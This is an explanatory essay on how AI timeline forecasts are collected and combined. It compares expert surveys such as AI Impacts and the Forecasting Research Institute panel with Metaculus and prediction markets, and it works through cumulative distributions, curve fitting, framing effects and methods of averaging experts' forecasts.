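# Forecasting AI timelines: asking experts for probability distributions or running prediction markets

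## What is an AI timeline forecast, and what are the two ways of collecting one?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or effect. Forecasters most often name artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though each source defines it differently. Governments, companies and researchers use these forecasts to decide how urgently to prepare.

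The event has no precedent, so forecasters can't estimate its probability directly from past frequencies. They can project trends in computing power and spending, but they still have to judge how long those trends will continue. There are two main ways to collect such judgements from many people. Researchers can ask experts how likely the event is to happen by various years. Or market operators can let people trade contracts that pay out if the event happens by a certain date, and observers can read the prices as forecasts.

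### Why a single date is a poor forecast

News reports on timelines usually lead with one year. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, asks when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive, meaning AI that can do every task unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, the year by which respondents gave it a 50% chance of arriving was 2061 in the 2016 round, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. In the latest round, which the group ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, it was 2042.

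The answer "2042" is a median, meaning that the respondents, taken together, think the event is as likely to come later (or never) as sooner. It doesn't mean "2042, give or take a few years", because the median doesn't show how unsure they are. One forecaster might be nearly certain that the event falls between 2038 and 2046, while another gives 20% to the next five years and 30% to never. Both can have a median of 2042, but they should give a government very different advice.

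It is also often unclear what a forecaster means by naming a single year. Some people give the median, the year by which they think the event is 50% likely to have happened, and others give the single most likely year. The median is usually later, because the event cannot happen before today but can happen arbitrarily late, which gives most timelines a long right tail. A forecaster might think 2029 is the most likely year and still put only a 25% chance on the event happening by the end of it. If 2029 then passes without the event, critics will call the forecast wrong, even though the forecaster gave that outcome a 75% chance.

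In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise planners to treat forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools, not point estimates to optimize around". They compare this to defence planning, where officials prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is. That seems right, but planners still need to know which scenarios deserve attention, and a spread of probabilities is far more useful for this than a single year.

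### How to read a cumulative distribution

Forecasters usually write such a spread as a cumulative distribution, which gives, for each year, the probability that the event will have happened by then. This probability can only stay the same or rise from one year to the next.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is a good example. The institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and other forecasters. In April and May 2026, it asked them how probable it is that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then in which year this would happen if it does. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human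 labour.

The median expert answered 80% to the first question. On the second, the median forecast was a 25% chance of arrival by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Those three probabilities assume that AGI arrives before 2100, so multiplying each by 0.8 gives the overall probability.

| Period | Probability if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| By 2050 | 50% | 40% |
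| By 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |
| In 2100 or later, or never | – | 20% |

(The right-hand column is approximate. It multiplies one group median by another, and perhaps no single expert holds exactly these views.)

The probability that AGI arrives between two years is the probability that it arrives by the later year minus the probability that it arrives by the earlier one. The overall chance of arrival after 2039 and by 2050 is therefore 40% minus 20%, or 20%.

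The median is the year in which the cumulative probability reaches 50%. In the middle column that is 2050, the year in the institute's headline finding. In the right-hand column the median falls between 2050 and 2065, at about 2057 if the probability rises evenly between those years. Both medians are legitimate answers to different questions, but quoting "2050" without its condition makes the experts' forecast seem about seven years earlier than it is.

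An interval is a range of years together with the probability that the event falls inside it. Forecasters often give the middle half, which runs from the 25% mark to the 75% mark. Here that is 2039 to 2065, assuming AGI arrives this century. Without that assumption, the same 26 years hold only 40% of the probability. Another common choice is the 80% interval, from the 10% mark to the 90% mark. The overall column doesn't show where this interval ends, because the cumulative probability reaches only 80% by the end of the century.

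Forecasters loosely call the last row the share for "never", though it also covers late arrival because few questions separate the two. A large share pushes the overall median later, and a forecaster who puts more than half of the probability on "never" has no median year. Forecasters quote medians rather than averages because an average would need a date for every outcome, and "never" has no date.

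This share varies a good deal between sources. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), a question on a public forecasting website, accepts dates up to 2199. In August 2025, the combined forecast put just 1.4% of its probability beyond that limit. Its median was July 2032, and its middle half ran from November 2027 to December 2041. The later quartile was more than nine years from the median and the earlier one less than five, which reflects the long right tail.

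### Asking experts and trading contracts

Expert elicitation is a structured way to get probabilities from people who know a field. For its latest round, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses belonging to researchers who had published at six leading AI research venues in 2023. Portfolio reports 2,052 replies, of which 1,580 remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake. Researchers running such a survey can name a year and ask for the probability that AI will reach a milestone by then (AI Impacts calls this the fixed-years framing), or name a probability and ask for the year (the fixed-probabilities framing). Either way, each respondent supplies a few points on a cumulative distribution. The researchers fit a curve to each respondent's points, then combine the curves.

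In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payoff depends on a future event. The simplest kind, a binary contract, pays a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Suppose a contract costs 30 cents and pays $1 if AGI arrives by the end of 2030. A trader who thinks the probability is 45% values the contract at 45 cents and expects to gain 15 cents on average by buying it. A trader who thinks the probability is 10% will want to sell. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down. If the price settles at 30 cents, observers read it as a probability of about 30%. This reading is approximate because fees, the wait for payment and the amount of money on each side also affect the price.

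Each such contract gives one point on a cumulative distribution. Getting more points requires a deadline series, meaning several contracts on the same event with successive deadlines. *Forecasting AGI*, a comparison of forecasting sites from early 2025, describes one on Manifold, where people trade with play money. Prices there implied a 14% chance of AGI before 2026, 47% before 2028 and 57% before 2029. A reader can interpret these figures in the same way as those in the table. The median fell during 2028, and the probability of AGI arriving in that year was 10%.

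A prediction market corrects its errors when informed people have enough incentive to trade against them. One of the main disputes about using markets to forecast AI timelines is whether people have that incentive when the event may be decades away. Because this is unsettled, the advice in Astral Codex Ten's *Prediction Market FAQ*, which supports markets, is too strong for AI timelines. It says that readers who cannot tell which of several competing experts to believe "should always trust a prediction market instead of any of them".

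### Forecasting platforms are neither

A forecasting platform falls between a survey and a market, since it collects and scores forecasts without any trading. Metaculus is the most cited platform for AI forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, a user sets a probability with a slider. For a question about a date, the user draws a distribution, combining up to five curves if one is too simple, and can place some of the probability beyond the end of the range if the question allows it. Metaculus publishes a median of users' forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones, and scores each forecaster once the outcome is known.

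Metaculus users don't buy or sell anything. The site acknowledges some similarities to a prediction market but states that it "ultimately is not one". Writers often group crowd forecasting with prediction markets anyway. Sarma and colleagues, for instance, discuss them under a single heading. This is convenient for a survey of the field, but it obscures the difference that matters when asking whether trading improves forecasts.

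Other writers make the opposite mistake and cite Metaculus as expert opinion. The site is open to the public, and most of its forecasters are not AI experts. That is not obviously a defect, since Metaculus points to research in which good forecasters often came from fields that had nothing to do with prediction. But a Metaculus median is the view of a self-selected group of people who like forecasting, so it is wrong to report it as "experts expect AGI by 2032".

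### Who forecasts, what they submit and what they stand to lose

Asking experts and running a prediction market can differ in three ways: who makes the forecast, what the forecaster submits, and what the forecaster stands to gain or lose by it. Any one of these can change without the others.

Who makes the forecast is a separate choice from whether to use a survey or a market. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting) and members of the public when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answers were 2030 for the experts, 2028 for the superforecasters and 2037 for the public. All three groups answered a survey, so the nine-year gap between the superforecasters and the public was not caused by trading. Markets can also be limited to particular groups.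 Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026), an essay by a former chief technology officer of Metaculus, mentions internal markets at Google, Microsoft and the CIA.

In a survey or on Metaculus, a forecast counts even if it matches everyone else's, but a trader who agrees with the current market price has no reason to trade. Traders who disagree with the price choose how much to stake, so it reflects their wealth and confidence as well as their number.

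Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest public prediction markets, risk real money, while traders on Manifold make the same kind of trade with play money. Metaculus users compete for scores, standing and some cash prizes, and a bad forecast can hurt only their reputation. Survey respondents usually risk even less, particularly when they answer anonymously.

People disagree about whether betting money improves forecasts. Supporters argue that traders with something to lose take more care. Gaia Dempsey, then chief executive of Metaculus, replied that forecasting platforms can outperform markets, and that large enough rewards tempt traders to manipulate an outcome instead of predicting it. She had an obvious interest in the comparison, but her worry about manipulation is reasonable for AI. *Forecasting AGI* reports that in early 2025 Kalshi and Polymarket both offered contracts on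 whether OpenAI would announce that year that it had achieved AGI, and a company can simply decide to make such an announcement.

The Metaculus median of July 2032 is almost 18 years earlier than the expert panel's 2050. Little can be inferred from this gap because the two groups contain different people, who face different rewards and answered questions with different definitions of AGI, several months apart. Neither group traded, so the gap is not evidence about prediction markets.

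### Three tests: usability, liquidity and fit

The practical dispute is about whether to collect AI timelines as stated distributions or as market prices, and it turns largely on three tests.

Usability depends on how much work it takes to record a belief. An expert who holds the view in the table can write down its five numbers in a few minutes. To express the same view by trading, the expert has to find contracts with suitable deadlines, compare each price with their own probability, decide how much to stake, and leave the money there until the contract pays out or someone else buys it.

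Liquidity is how much people can trade without moving the price far. Surveys don't need it, because an answer counts whether or not anyone would bet against it. In a market with little liquidity, one person with a modest sum can shift the price, and an expert who spots the mistake can earn very little by correcting it. AI contracts are a small share of prediction market trading. Asterisk counts dozens of markets on AI, with $25 million of trading on which laboratories will have the top models on certain dates, compared with $3.8 billion in markets on wars and other risks. That $25 million is mostly on the near future, so it is little evidence of how much people would stake on AGI by 2050.

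Another problem is that a yes-or-no contract captures only one point on a forecaster's probability distribution over dates. A price of 20 cents on "AGI by 2039" would fit the views of the experts in the table, who expect AGI to come most probably in the decades after that. It would fit equally well with the view that AGI will arrive by 2039 or not at all. A second contract with a deadline of 2065 would distinguish these views, if enough people could be persuaded to trade it.

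## How is a probability distribution over years obtained from an expert?

Few experts have a full cumulative distribution in their heads, so a researcher has to ask for a few points on it and then fill in the rest. The choice of questions has moved the resulting dates by decades.

### The question formats

A fixed-years question might ask how likely AI is to reach a milestone within 10, 20 and 40 years. A fixed-probabilities question might ask for the years by which the chance that AI has reached it will be 10%, 50% and 90%. Each format produces three pairs of a year and a probability.

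People also use fixed probabilities when they write about their views. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

In another format, the expert divides the future into intervals, or bins, on a screen and types a probability for each one. The blogger's forecast would be entered as 25% up to the end of 2027, 25% for 2028 to 2034, 25% for 2035 to 2045, and 25% for anything later, including never. The software adds the probabilities from the earliest bin to the latest to get the cumulative distribution.

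A perfectly consistent forecaster would produce the same curve in every format. AI researchers don't.

### How AI Impacts runs its surveys

Most of the evidence on this comes from the AI Impacts surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the first round, whose design later rounds largely follow. In 2016 the survey team contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and 352 replied. The survey took about 12 minutes, was confidential and came with a payment. The invitation didn't mention the topic, because people with strong views about the future of AI might otherwise have been more eager to answer.

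Each respondent got a random subset of the questions. For questions about timing, some respondents gave probabilities for fixed years and others gave years for fixed probabilities. Respondents were told to consider when something would be feasible, not when people would adopt it.

The organisers also compared respondents with a random sample of non-respondents, who had more citations on average (4,528 against 2,741) and had been in the field longer (11.1 years against 8.6). Neither citations nor seniority predicted a respondent's timeline, but the region where they had been an undergraduate did. The combined forecast of those who had studied in Asia gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America. Who responds can therefore affect the forecast at least as much as how the question is worded.

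AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists the later rounds, with 738 respondents in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the questions that year were nearly identical to those of 2016 and 2022. This makes the rounds unusually easy to compare, but any flaw in the original wording carries over.

### From three answers to a curve

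For each respondent, the researchers fit a gamma distribution to the three answers. This is a family of curves for quantities that can't be negative, such as waiting times, and it has a long right tail. Two numbers pick out one member of the family. The shape, k, governs how the probability is spread between early and late years, and the scale, θ, stretches the curve along the time axis. Write F(t) for the probability that the curve gives to arrival within t years. If the respondent gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for t₁, t₂ and t₃ years, a computer searches for the k and θ that minimise

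(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))².

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that in the 2023 survey, the median answers to the fixed-probabilities questions about high-level machine intelligence were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. For a respondent who gave exactly these answers, the search might start with k = 1 and stretch the curve until it passes through the middle point. That curve is too spread out, so the computer raises k and shrinks θ until it can't reduce the total error.

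| | Within 5 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent's answers | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| First try: k = 1, θ = 28.9 | 16% | 50% | 82% |
| Best fit: k = 1.59, θ = 15.6 | 9.6% | 50.6% | 89.6% |

The researchers can now read off a probability for any year, including years they didn't ask about. This respondent's curve gives about 24% within 10 years and 82% within 40. Once every respondent has a curve, the researchers average the curves across both formats.

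The fit isn't always this good. A curve with two adjustable numbers can pass through any two of a respondent's points, but usually not all three. Adamczewski found a respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years and whose fitted curve gave 99.98%. Least squares counts this as an error of ten percentage points, the same as fitting 60% to an answer of 50%. But the respondent's odds were 9 to 1, while the curve's are roughly 7,000 to 1. Adamczewski judges that more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor.

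He proposes using curves flexible enough to pass through all three points. To keep the gamma distribution, he recommends minimising the log loss, −[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)], where p is the stated probability and q the fitted one, because this penalises errors near 0% and 100% much more heavily. Neither change made much difference to the combined forecast. The poor fits are therefore a good reason not to quote an individual respondent's curve, but they don't undermine the headline dates.

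Extrapolating beyond the years a survey asks about is a bigger problem than some critics recognize. In 2023, AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation. The median fixed-years answers were 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. A gamma curve fits those three numbers to within about half a percentage point, and it reaches 50% roughly 150 years after the survey. But a respondent who gave those answers said nothing about what happens after year 50, so the choice of a gamma distribution determines how the remaining 90% of the probability is spread over later years.

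### Fixed years give later dates than fixed probabilities

Grace and colleagues assigned the formats at random, so the two groups of respondents should have held similar views on average. But their answers differed on every question about timing. After adjustment for region, gender, seniority and citations, the fixed-probabilities group's timelines for high-level machine intelligence were about 29% shorter, though the data are compatible with anything from 1% to 49%.

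These results are hard to compare with those of a follow-up survey that Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran in 2019. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), Zhang's team reworded many of the questions and changed the definition of high-level machine intelligence.

The effect is clearest in the 2023 data. The middle column below comes from the gamma curve in the worked example, and the right-hand column gives the median answers of people given fixed years.

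| Time after the survey | Implied by fixed-probabilities answers | Median fixed-years answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 24% | 10% |
| 20 years | 51% | 30% |
| 40 years | 82% | 50% |

So the probability reaches 50% after 20 years in one format and after 40 in the other. The effect also appears with nearer, more concrete milestones. When AI Impacts asked how likely it was that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043, the median answer was 50%. When it asked other respondents for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, about 85% of them named 2043 or earlier.

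Nobody has established why this happens. Perhaps respondents give a cautiously low probability for the next 10 years and then don't raise it enough for the later years. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on which format is more accurate, so they averaged the two. This is a reasonable compromise, but neither group gave the resulting date.

The 2023 round is the latest for which Adamczewski breaks down the answers by format. Portfolio gives only combined dates for the December 2024 round. The effect appeared in every earlier round with a breakdown, so it would be surprising if it had vanished by then.

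### Every task and every occupation

The wording of the milestone has an even larger effect. AI Impacts asks some respondents when machines will be able to do every task ("high-level machine intelligence") and others when machines will be able to do every occupation ("full automation of labour"). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the preprint on the 2023 survey, argues that an occupation is either a complex task or a collection of tasks. Machines that could do every task should therefore be able to do every occupation, or be close to it.

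Respondents put the two events more than 50 years apart. In 2016, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 45 years for tasks and within 122 years for occupations. The gap was about a century in 2022 and 69 years in 2023. Portfolio reports 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations in the latest survey, which narrows the gap to 56 years.

The questions differ in more than their definitions. Only the tasks question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, and only the occupations question follows a series of questions about particular jobs. The assumption about science should make the tasks date a little earlier, but it could explain the 69-year gap only if respondents thought such a disruption very likely.

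The questions about particular jobs seem more important. In 2016, respondents from Asia expected machines to be able to do every task within 30 years, but an AI researcher's job only after 109 years. "Every task" includes the tasks of an AI researcher, so these answers can't both be right. A plausible explanation is that people asked about a job they know well think of everything in it that is hard to automate, while "every task" brings little to mind.

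Sarma and colleagues cite the 69-year gap as evidence of framing effects, but they describe the tasks question as being about machines that "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That wording comes from an older survey, and Grace and colleagues deliberately made it stricter. The mistake makes the gap look less strange than it is, because readers would expect "most professions" to be automated well before "all occupations".

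A journalist or researcher who reports only one of these dates makes a large choice for the reader. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 preprint. Of the seven that reported either date, six gave only the tasks date and one gave both. He recommends treating the two questions as versions of the same question and weighting them equally, which puts the 50% year at 2073. That would stop people from picking the date they prefer, though 2073 is again a compromise between groups that disagree.

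He also raises the possibility that the wide differences between answers reflect experts' lack of a stable opinion more than disagreement among them. If so, respondents work out their forecasts when they see the question, and the wording influences their answers. I think the evidence from random assignment supports this reading.

 

### The LessWrong thread of 2020

In a small experiment in August 2020, three users of LessWrong, a discussion forum with a long-standing interest in AI, invited others to post their timelines for human-level AGI as full distributions. They used Elicit, a tool for building probability distributions that the research organisation Ought was then developing.

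In Elicit, a participant typed a start date, an end date and a probability for each bin. The range ran from January 2021 to January 2100, with a separate place to enter the probability of anything later, including never. Elicit turned the bins into a smooth curve and saved it at a link, where other people could open it, copy it and overlay it on their own curves.

Fourteen people posted forecasts. The organiser's write-up, *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread*, combines them into one distribution, weighting each forecast by the votes its comment received. The combined distribution has a long right tail, so its median, 20 June 2047, is later than its most likely date, 2 November 2033. The earliest individual median was June 2030 and the latest was after 2100.

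Most participants tied their bins to named scenarios. They assigned some probability to AGI from existing methods, typically between 2023 and 2033, and more to AGI after a fundamental breakthrough, typically between 2035 and 2060. They assigned the rest to AGI arriving after 2100 or never, for instance because of a catastrophe or a decision not to build it.

Ethan Perez, one of the participants, showed his arithmetic. He thought existing methods would have to pass three stages: human-level language, then vision, then action in the world. He gave the stages chances of 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2, which multiply to 1/4, so he put 25% on this route, with a median of 2029. He spread the other 75% evenly over the century, apart from a share for dates after 2100. A reader who disagreed could say which of these numbers was wrong, but couldn't do so if he had given only "2046".

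Another participant noted that AI research had begun in earnest 64 years earlier, in 1956, and assumed a 50% chance that AGI would take at least another 64 years. His rule gives a probability of t / (t + 64) that AGI arrives within t years, or 25% after 21 years, 50% after 64 and 75% after 192. Someone then pointed out that this puts more probability on the next year than on any later one, which seemed wrong given what people knew about AI at the time. This is a good objection, and it was much easier to make because the whole curve was visible.

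The organisers hoped that comparing curves would change people's minds. Only two of the 14 participants recorded a change in the thread, though the write-up mentions several more elsewhere. Ben Pace first gave a 30% probability to humanity reaching a stable state in which nobody could build AGI unilaterally, then cut it to 15% after another user called it wildly optimistic. Perez raised his probability for dates after 2100 from 5% to 15% after feedback. These changes don't show that the new numbers were better. An organiser also used the differences between two curves to propose a bet.

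The thread left "human-level AGI" undefined, and the organiser concluded that this worked surprisingly well because participants supplied their own interpretations, which made their disagreements about meaning visible. Tim Dettmers, for example, required a system that makes no "silly" mistakes and produced a very different curve, while Rohin Shah forecast transformative AI instead. One commenter objected that the numbers meant little if AGI could mean so many things. A loose question does help show what people disagree about, but it makes the combined median close to meaningless. The organiser herself offered the June 2047 figure mostly as a curiosity.

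### What an expert has to do, and what goes wrong

Giving three numbers per milestone takes very little work. The 2016 respondents answered questions about several milestones, and much else, in 12 minutes. Assigning probabilities to bins takes longer, especially for someone who wants to base them on scenarios, but several people in the thread described their forecasts as quick. None of these formats requires the expert to know any statistics beyond what a probability is, but the hard part is noticing when the recorded forecast isn't the one they meant.

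Fixed-probabilities questions have no good answer for people who think the event may never happen. An expert who gives AGI an 80% chance of ever arriving can't name a year by which it is 90% likely to have arrived. In 2023 the median answer to the 90% question for high-level machine intelligence was 50 years, but the mean was about 457,000 years, so some respondents must have entered enormous numbers, perhaps because they meant "never" and had no other way to answer.

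Fixed-years questions let such an expert answer honestly, but they also encourage answers that are too certain. More than a quarter of respondents gave a probability of 100% that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2073. They were probably rounding up, because a literal 100% leaves no chance that even a war or a long halt in research would delay this past 2073.

Bins produced a different set of mistakes, even among people who enjoy forecasting:

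- Pace accidentally put probability in 2080 to 2100 that he had meant for after 2100.
- Dettmers thought AGI would arrive around 2035 to 2037 or not at all, and at first gave no probability to later dates. A friend told him to put the "never" share after 2100.
- Perez wanted a flat tail, but Elicit's smoothing made it slope downwards. He noticed only when someone recalculated his forecast from his written description.
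- Another forecast had a tail so thin that it implied AGI would probably never come if it hadn't come by 2080. A reader suspected that the participant had simply used too few bins.

Other people caught most of these errors because the curves were public. Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys had no chance to catch such errors because, as Adamczewski points out, they typed numbers into text boxes and never saw the curve that the researchers later fitted.

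Established elicitation protocols have the expert check the resulting distribution. One of the best known is the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), which the statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed. A facilitator first reviews the evidence with the experts and gives them practice questions. Each expert then writes down the lowest and highest plausible values before making a central estimate, because people who start from a best guess tend to stay too close to it.

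Next the expert gives a median, then splits each half to get the quartiles. SHELF also has a version in which the expert stacks chips in bins, with each chip standing for a small, equal share of the probability. The facilitator fits a curve on the spot and reads back an implication the expert hasn't stated, such as "this gives a 5% chance that it takes until 2090", and the expert revises the answers until the curve looks right.

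For AI timelines, this procedure needs one change, because an event that may never happen has no highest plausible year. The facilitator can first ask for the probability that the event happens by some cutoff, then for the distribution of dates assuming it does.

Reading the fitted curve back to the expert is also the most promising way to address the framing effects. An expert who has named 20 years for a 50% chance could see that the curve gives 82% within 40 years, and say whether that is too high. If they would have answered 50% when asked directly about 40 years, they would have to reconcile the two answers. This would make the forecast consistent, though not necessarily accurate.

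A facilitated session can take several hours for a handful of quantities, which makes it impractical for a survey of 1,580 researchers. But an online survey could draw each respondent's curve and let them adjust it before submitting, which would add perhaps a minute per question.

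## How are experts' distributions combined, and what gives experts a reason to be careful?

A survey of AI researchers can produce more than a thousand probability distributions, which the organisers have to combine into one. The method they use can shift the early part of the forecast by nearly a decade.

### Averaging probabilities and averaging dates

Suppose expert A gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Expert B gives the same three probabilities for 2050, 2070 and 2100.

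An organiser can average the two experts' probabilities for each year. A gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2030 and B gives almost none, so the combined forecast for 2030 is about 25%. By 2070, A is nearly certain and B gives 50%, so the combined forecast is about 75%. Alternatively, the organiser can average the two experts' dates for each probability. A reaches 25% in 2028 and B in 2050, so the combined forecast reaches 25% in 2039.

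| | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 2028 | 2030 | 2034 |
| Expert B | 2050 | 2070 | 2100 |
| Average of the probabilities | about 2030 | about 2041 | about 2070 |
| Average of the dates | 2039 | 2050 | 2067 |

(The 2041 depends on the shape of the curves between and beyond the quartiles. I assumed smooth curves with long right tails.)

The difference matters most for near-term planning. Averaging the probabilities gives at least a 37.5% chance of AGI by 2034, because A alone contributes half of 75%, while averaging the dates doesn't give even a 25% chance until 2039.

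Averaging probabilities makes sense if one expert is roughly right and nobody knows which, so A's and B's curves each have a 50% chance of applying. Averaging dates treats the experts' estimates more like noisy measurements of the same quantity, whose errors partly cancel. In this example, it gives a median of 2050, but A is almost sure that AGI will exist by then.

*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* shows that averaging experts' probabilities and averaging their quantiles (here, the dates at each probability) always give the same mean, but averaging quantiles always gives a narrower distribution. The narrowing can help when experts are underconfident, but in practice it often goes too far. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, used data from 49 expert studies to check whether true values fell inside the averaged ranges about as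 often as they should. The ranges failed a statistical test at the 5% level in 28 of the studies, and at the 0.1% level in 15. When experts disagree by decades, averaging their probabilities seems safer.

Averaging probabilities also limits the effect of "never" answers. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, when a respondent typed "never" or "infinity" instead of a number of years, the AI Impacts team entered 100 million years. If the team had averaged dates, one such answer among 1,000 would have added about 100,000 years to the mean. One in about 220 would explain the 2023 survey's mean of 457,000 years for a 90% chance. Because the team averages probabilities instead, one respondent among 1,000 can lower the combined probability for any year by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

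Some forecasters prefer to average log odds, which gives more influence to very confident answers. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers two experts who give an event 1% and 10%. Averaging the log odds gives about 3.2%, while averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%. The post argues for 5.5% when you have no idea which expert to trust. A more practical objection for surveys is that a single answer of 100% forces the log-odds average to 100%, and many AI Impacts respondents gave that answer about retail salespeople.

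The Forecasting Research Institute instead reports the median answer to each question. This protects the result from extreme answers, but medians of quartiles can hide disagreement much as averaged dates can. The institute asked its standing panel of experts (LEAP) what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the paper that describes the panel, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the median answers for the lower and upper quartiles were 9% and 28%. When they averaged the experts' full distributions, the middle half of the combined distribution ran from 7.3% to 34.6%.

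The averaged distribution is wider because its variance combines the experts' own uncertainty, measured by the average of their variances, with their disagreement, measured by the variance of their means. Across LEAP's early questions, each made up about half of the total variance. The panel's middle half for AGI, 2039 to 2065, also consists of medians, so it probably understates how much the panel's views vary.

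Averages can also give forecasts unequal weights. After the LessWrong thread, the organiser built Ethan Perez a new forecast from 25% of his own curve for existing methods, 60% of another participant's curve and 15% for AGI after 2100 or never. *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread* reports that this moved his median from 2046 to 2040. Perez thought the mixture matched his beliefs better, but worried that it counted some scenarios twice, because the other curve already allowed for AGI from existing methods. Surveys have a similar problem, because the answers of researchers who have read the same papers aren't fully independent evidence.

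The organisers can also leave some of the combining to the experts. In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own, usually over several rounds. Sarma and colleagues cite a review of 13 Delphi studies on the future of AI, and note that the method tends to be slow and to lose participants.

### Weighting experts by their track record

If some experts forecast better than others, weighting them equally wastes information. The best-known remedy is Roger Cooke's Classical Model. Experts first answer calibration questions whose answers the analyst knows, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, they give a range from their 5th to their 95th percentile. A well-calibrated expert who answers 20 such questions should have about two true values fall outside the ranges. An expert with eight outside is badly overconfident and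 gets a weight close to zero, regardless of reputation. Among the experts who pass, those with narrower ranges get more weight. *3.5.1 Averaging quantiles*, a page from a TU Delft course on the method, explains that the analyst then takes a weighted average of the experts' distributions, not of their quantiles.

This works for quantities that resemble ones people have measured before. Nobody has a track record of predicting when AGI will arrive, so the calibration questions would have to be about nearer events, such as next year's benchmark scores or investment. Murphy and colleagues plan to study how accuracy on such questions relates to long-run forecasts. That would be useful, but being right about a benchmark in 2027 is only weak evidence of being right about full automation in 2060. The answers to near-term questions are also correlated. An expert who believes that progress will be fast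 might get ten of them right in a fast year, which should count as closer to one success than to ten.

General forecasting skill also isn't a clear basis for weighting forecasts about AI. The institute compared past accuracy with AI forecasts among members of the public who had taken part in its earlier studies. The correlations were weak, between −0.2 and 0.27. More accurate people tended to expect slower progress in drug discovery and autonomous vehicles but more investment in AI, so giving them extra weight wouldn't push every forecast in the same direction.

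### Who gets an invitation and who answers

No method of averaging can recover the views of people who don't respond. In 2023, only 15% of the 18,459 people whom AI Impacts reached by email responded. AI Impacts had offered all of them $50 after finding, in a test on a small group, that the reward substantially raised the response rate. In the latest round, the response rate was lower, at about 10%.

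If the 15% who answered gave an event a 50% chance on average, and the other 85% would have said 30%, the average for everyone would be 33%. *Thousands of AI Authors* looked for signs of nonresponse bias and found none large enough to affect the results much, though researchers can only compare respondents and non-respondents on characteristics they can observe.

Asking people in person gets more answers. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes a survey at three AI conferences in 2018, where the organisers approached attendees at random and 40.4% of those who gave an email address completed the questionnaire. But one included the annual conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), whose attendees presumably take AGI more seriously than most AI researchers do. The sample may therefore be unrepresentative despite the good response rate.

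LEAP's organisers compared the people who responded with everyone they had invited. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about advanced AI is common, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents. Staff of top AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited and 8% of respondents. The organisers adjusted for these differences by raking, a standard polling technique that gives more weight to under-represented groups until the sample matches the invited population on characteristics such as age, experience and affiliation. The headline results hardly changed, which is good evidence that the extra effective altruists didn't drive them. It is weaker evidence that the shortage of laboratory staff didn't matter, because raking assumes that the staff who responded think like those who didn't.

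People who build AI may not be good at forecasting it. *Thousands of AI Authors* concedes that its respondents are experts in AI research, not AI forecasting, and that subject experts in other fields have often forecast poorly. They know the technology, but a date for full automation also depends on investment, regulation and the supply of chips, which most of them don't study. LEAP therefore includes economists, policy specialists, computer scientists and people in industry. Differences between these groups were small and rarely statistically significant, though superforecasters expected slightly less progress than the experts did. Profession therefore seems to make little difference to forecasts, at least among people willing to join such a panel.

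### Scores that reward honesty

AI Impacts pays people for answering, whether or not they think hard. To reward care, the organiser has to score the forecasts, but some scoring formulas reward experts for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose an expert thinks AGI has a 20% chance of arriving before 2035, a 50% chance between 2035 and 2050, and a 30% chance after that or never. If the organiser paid $1 for each percentage point on the period that turned out to be right, the expert would earn an average of $38 by reporting those probabilities and $50 by putting 100% on the middle period.

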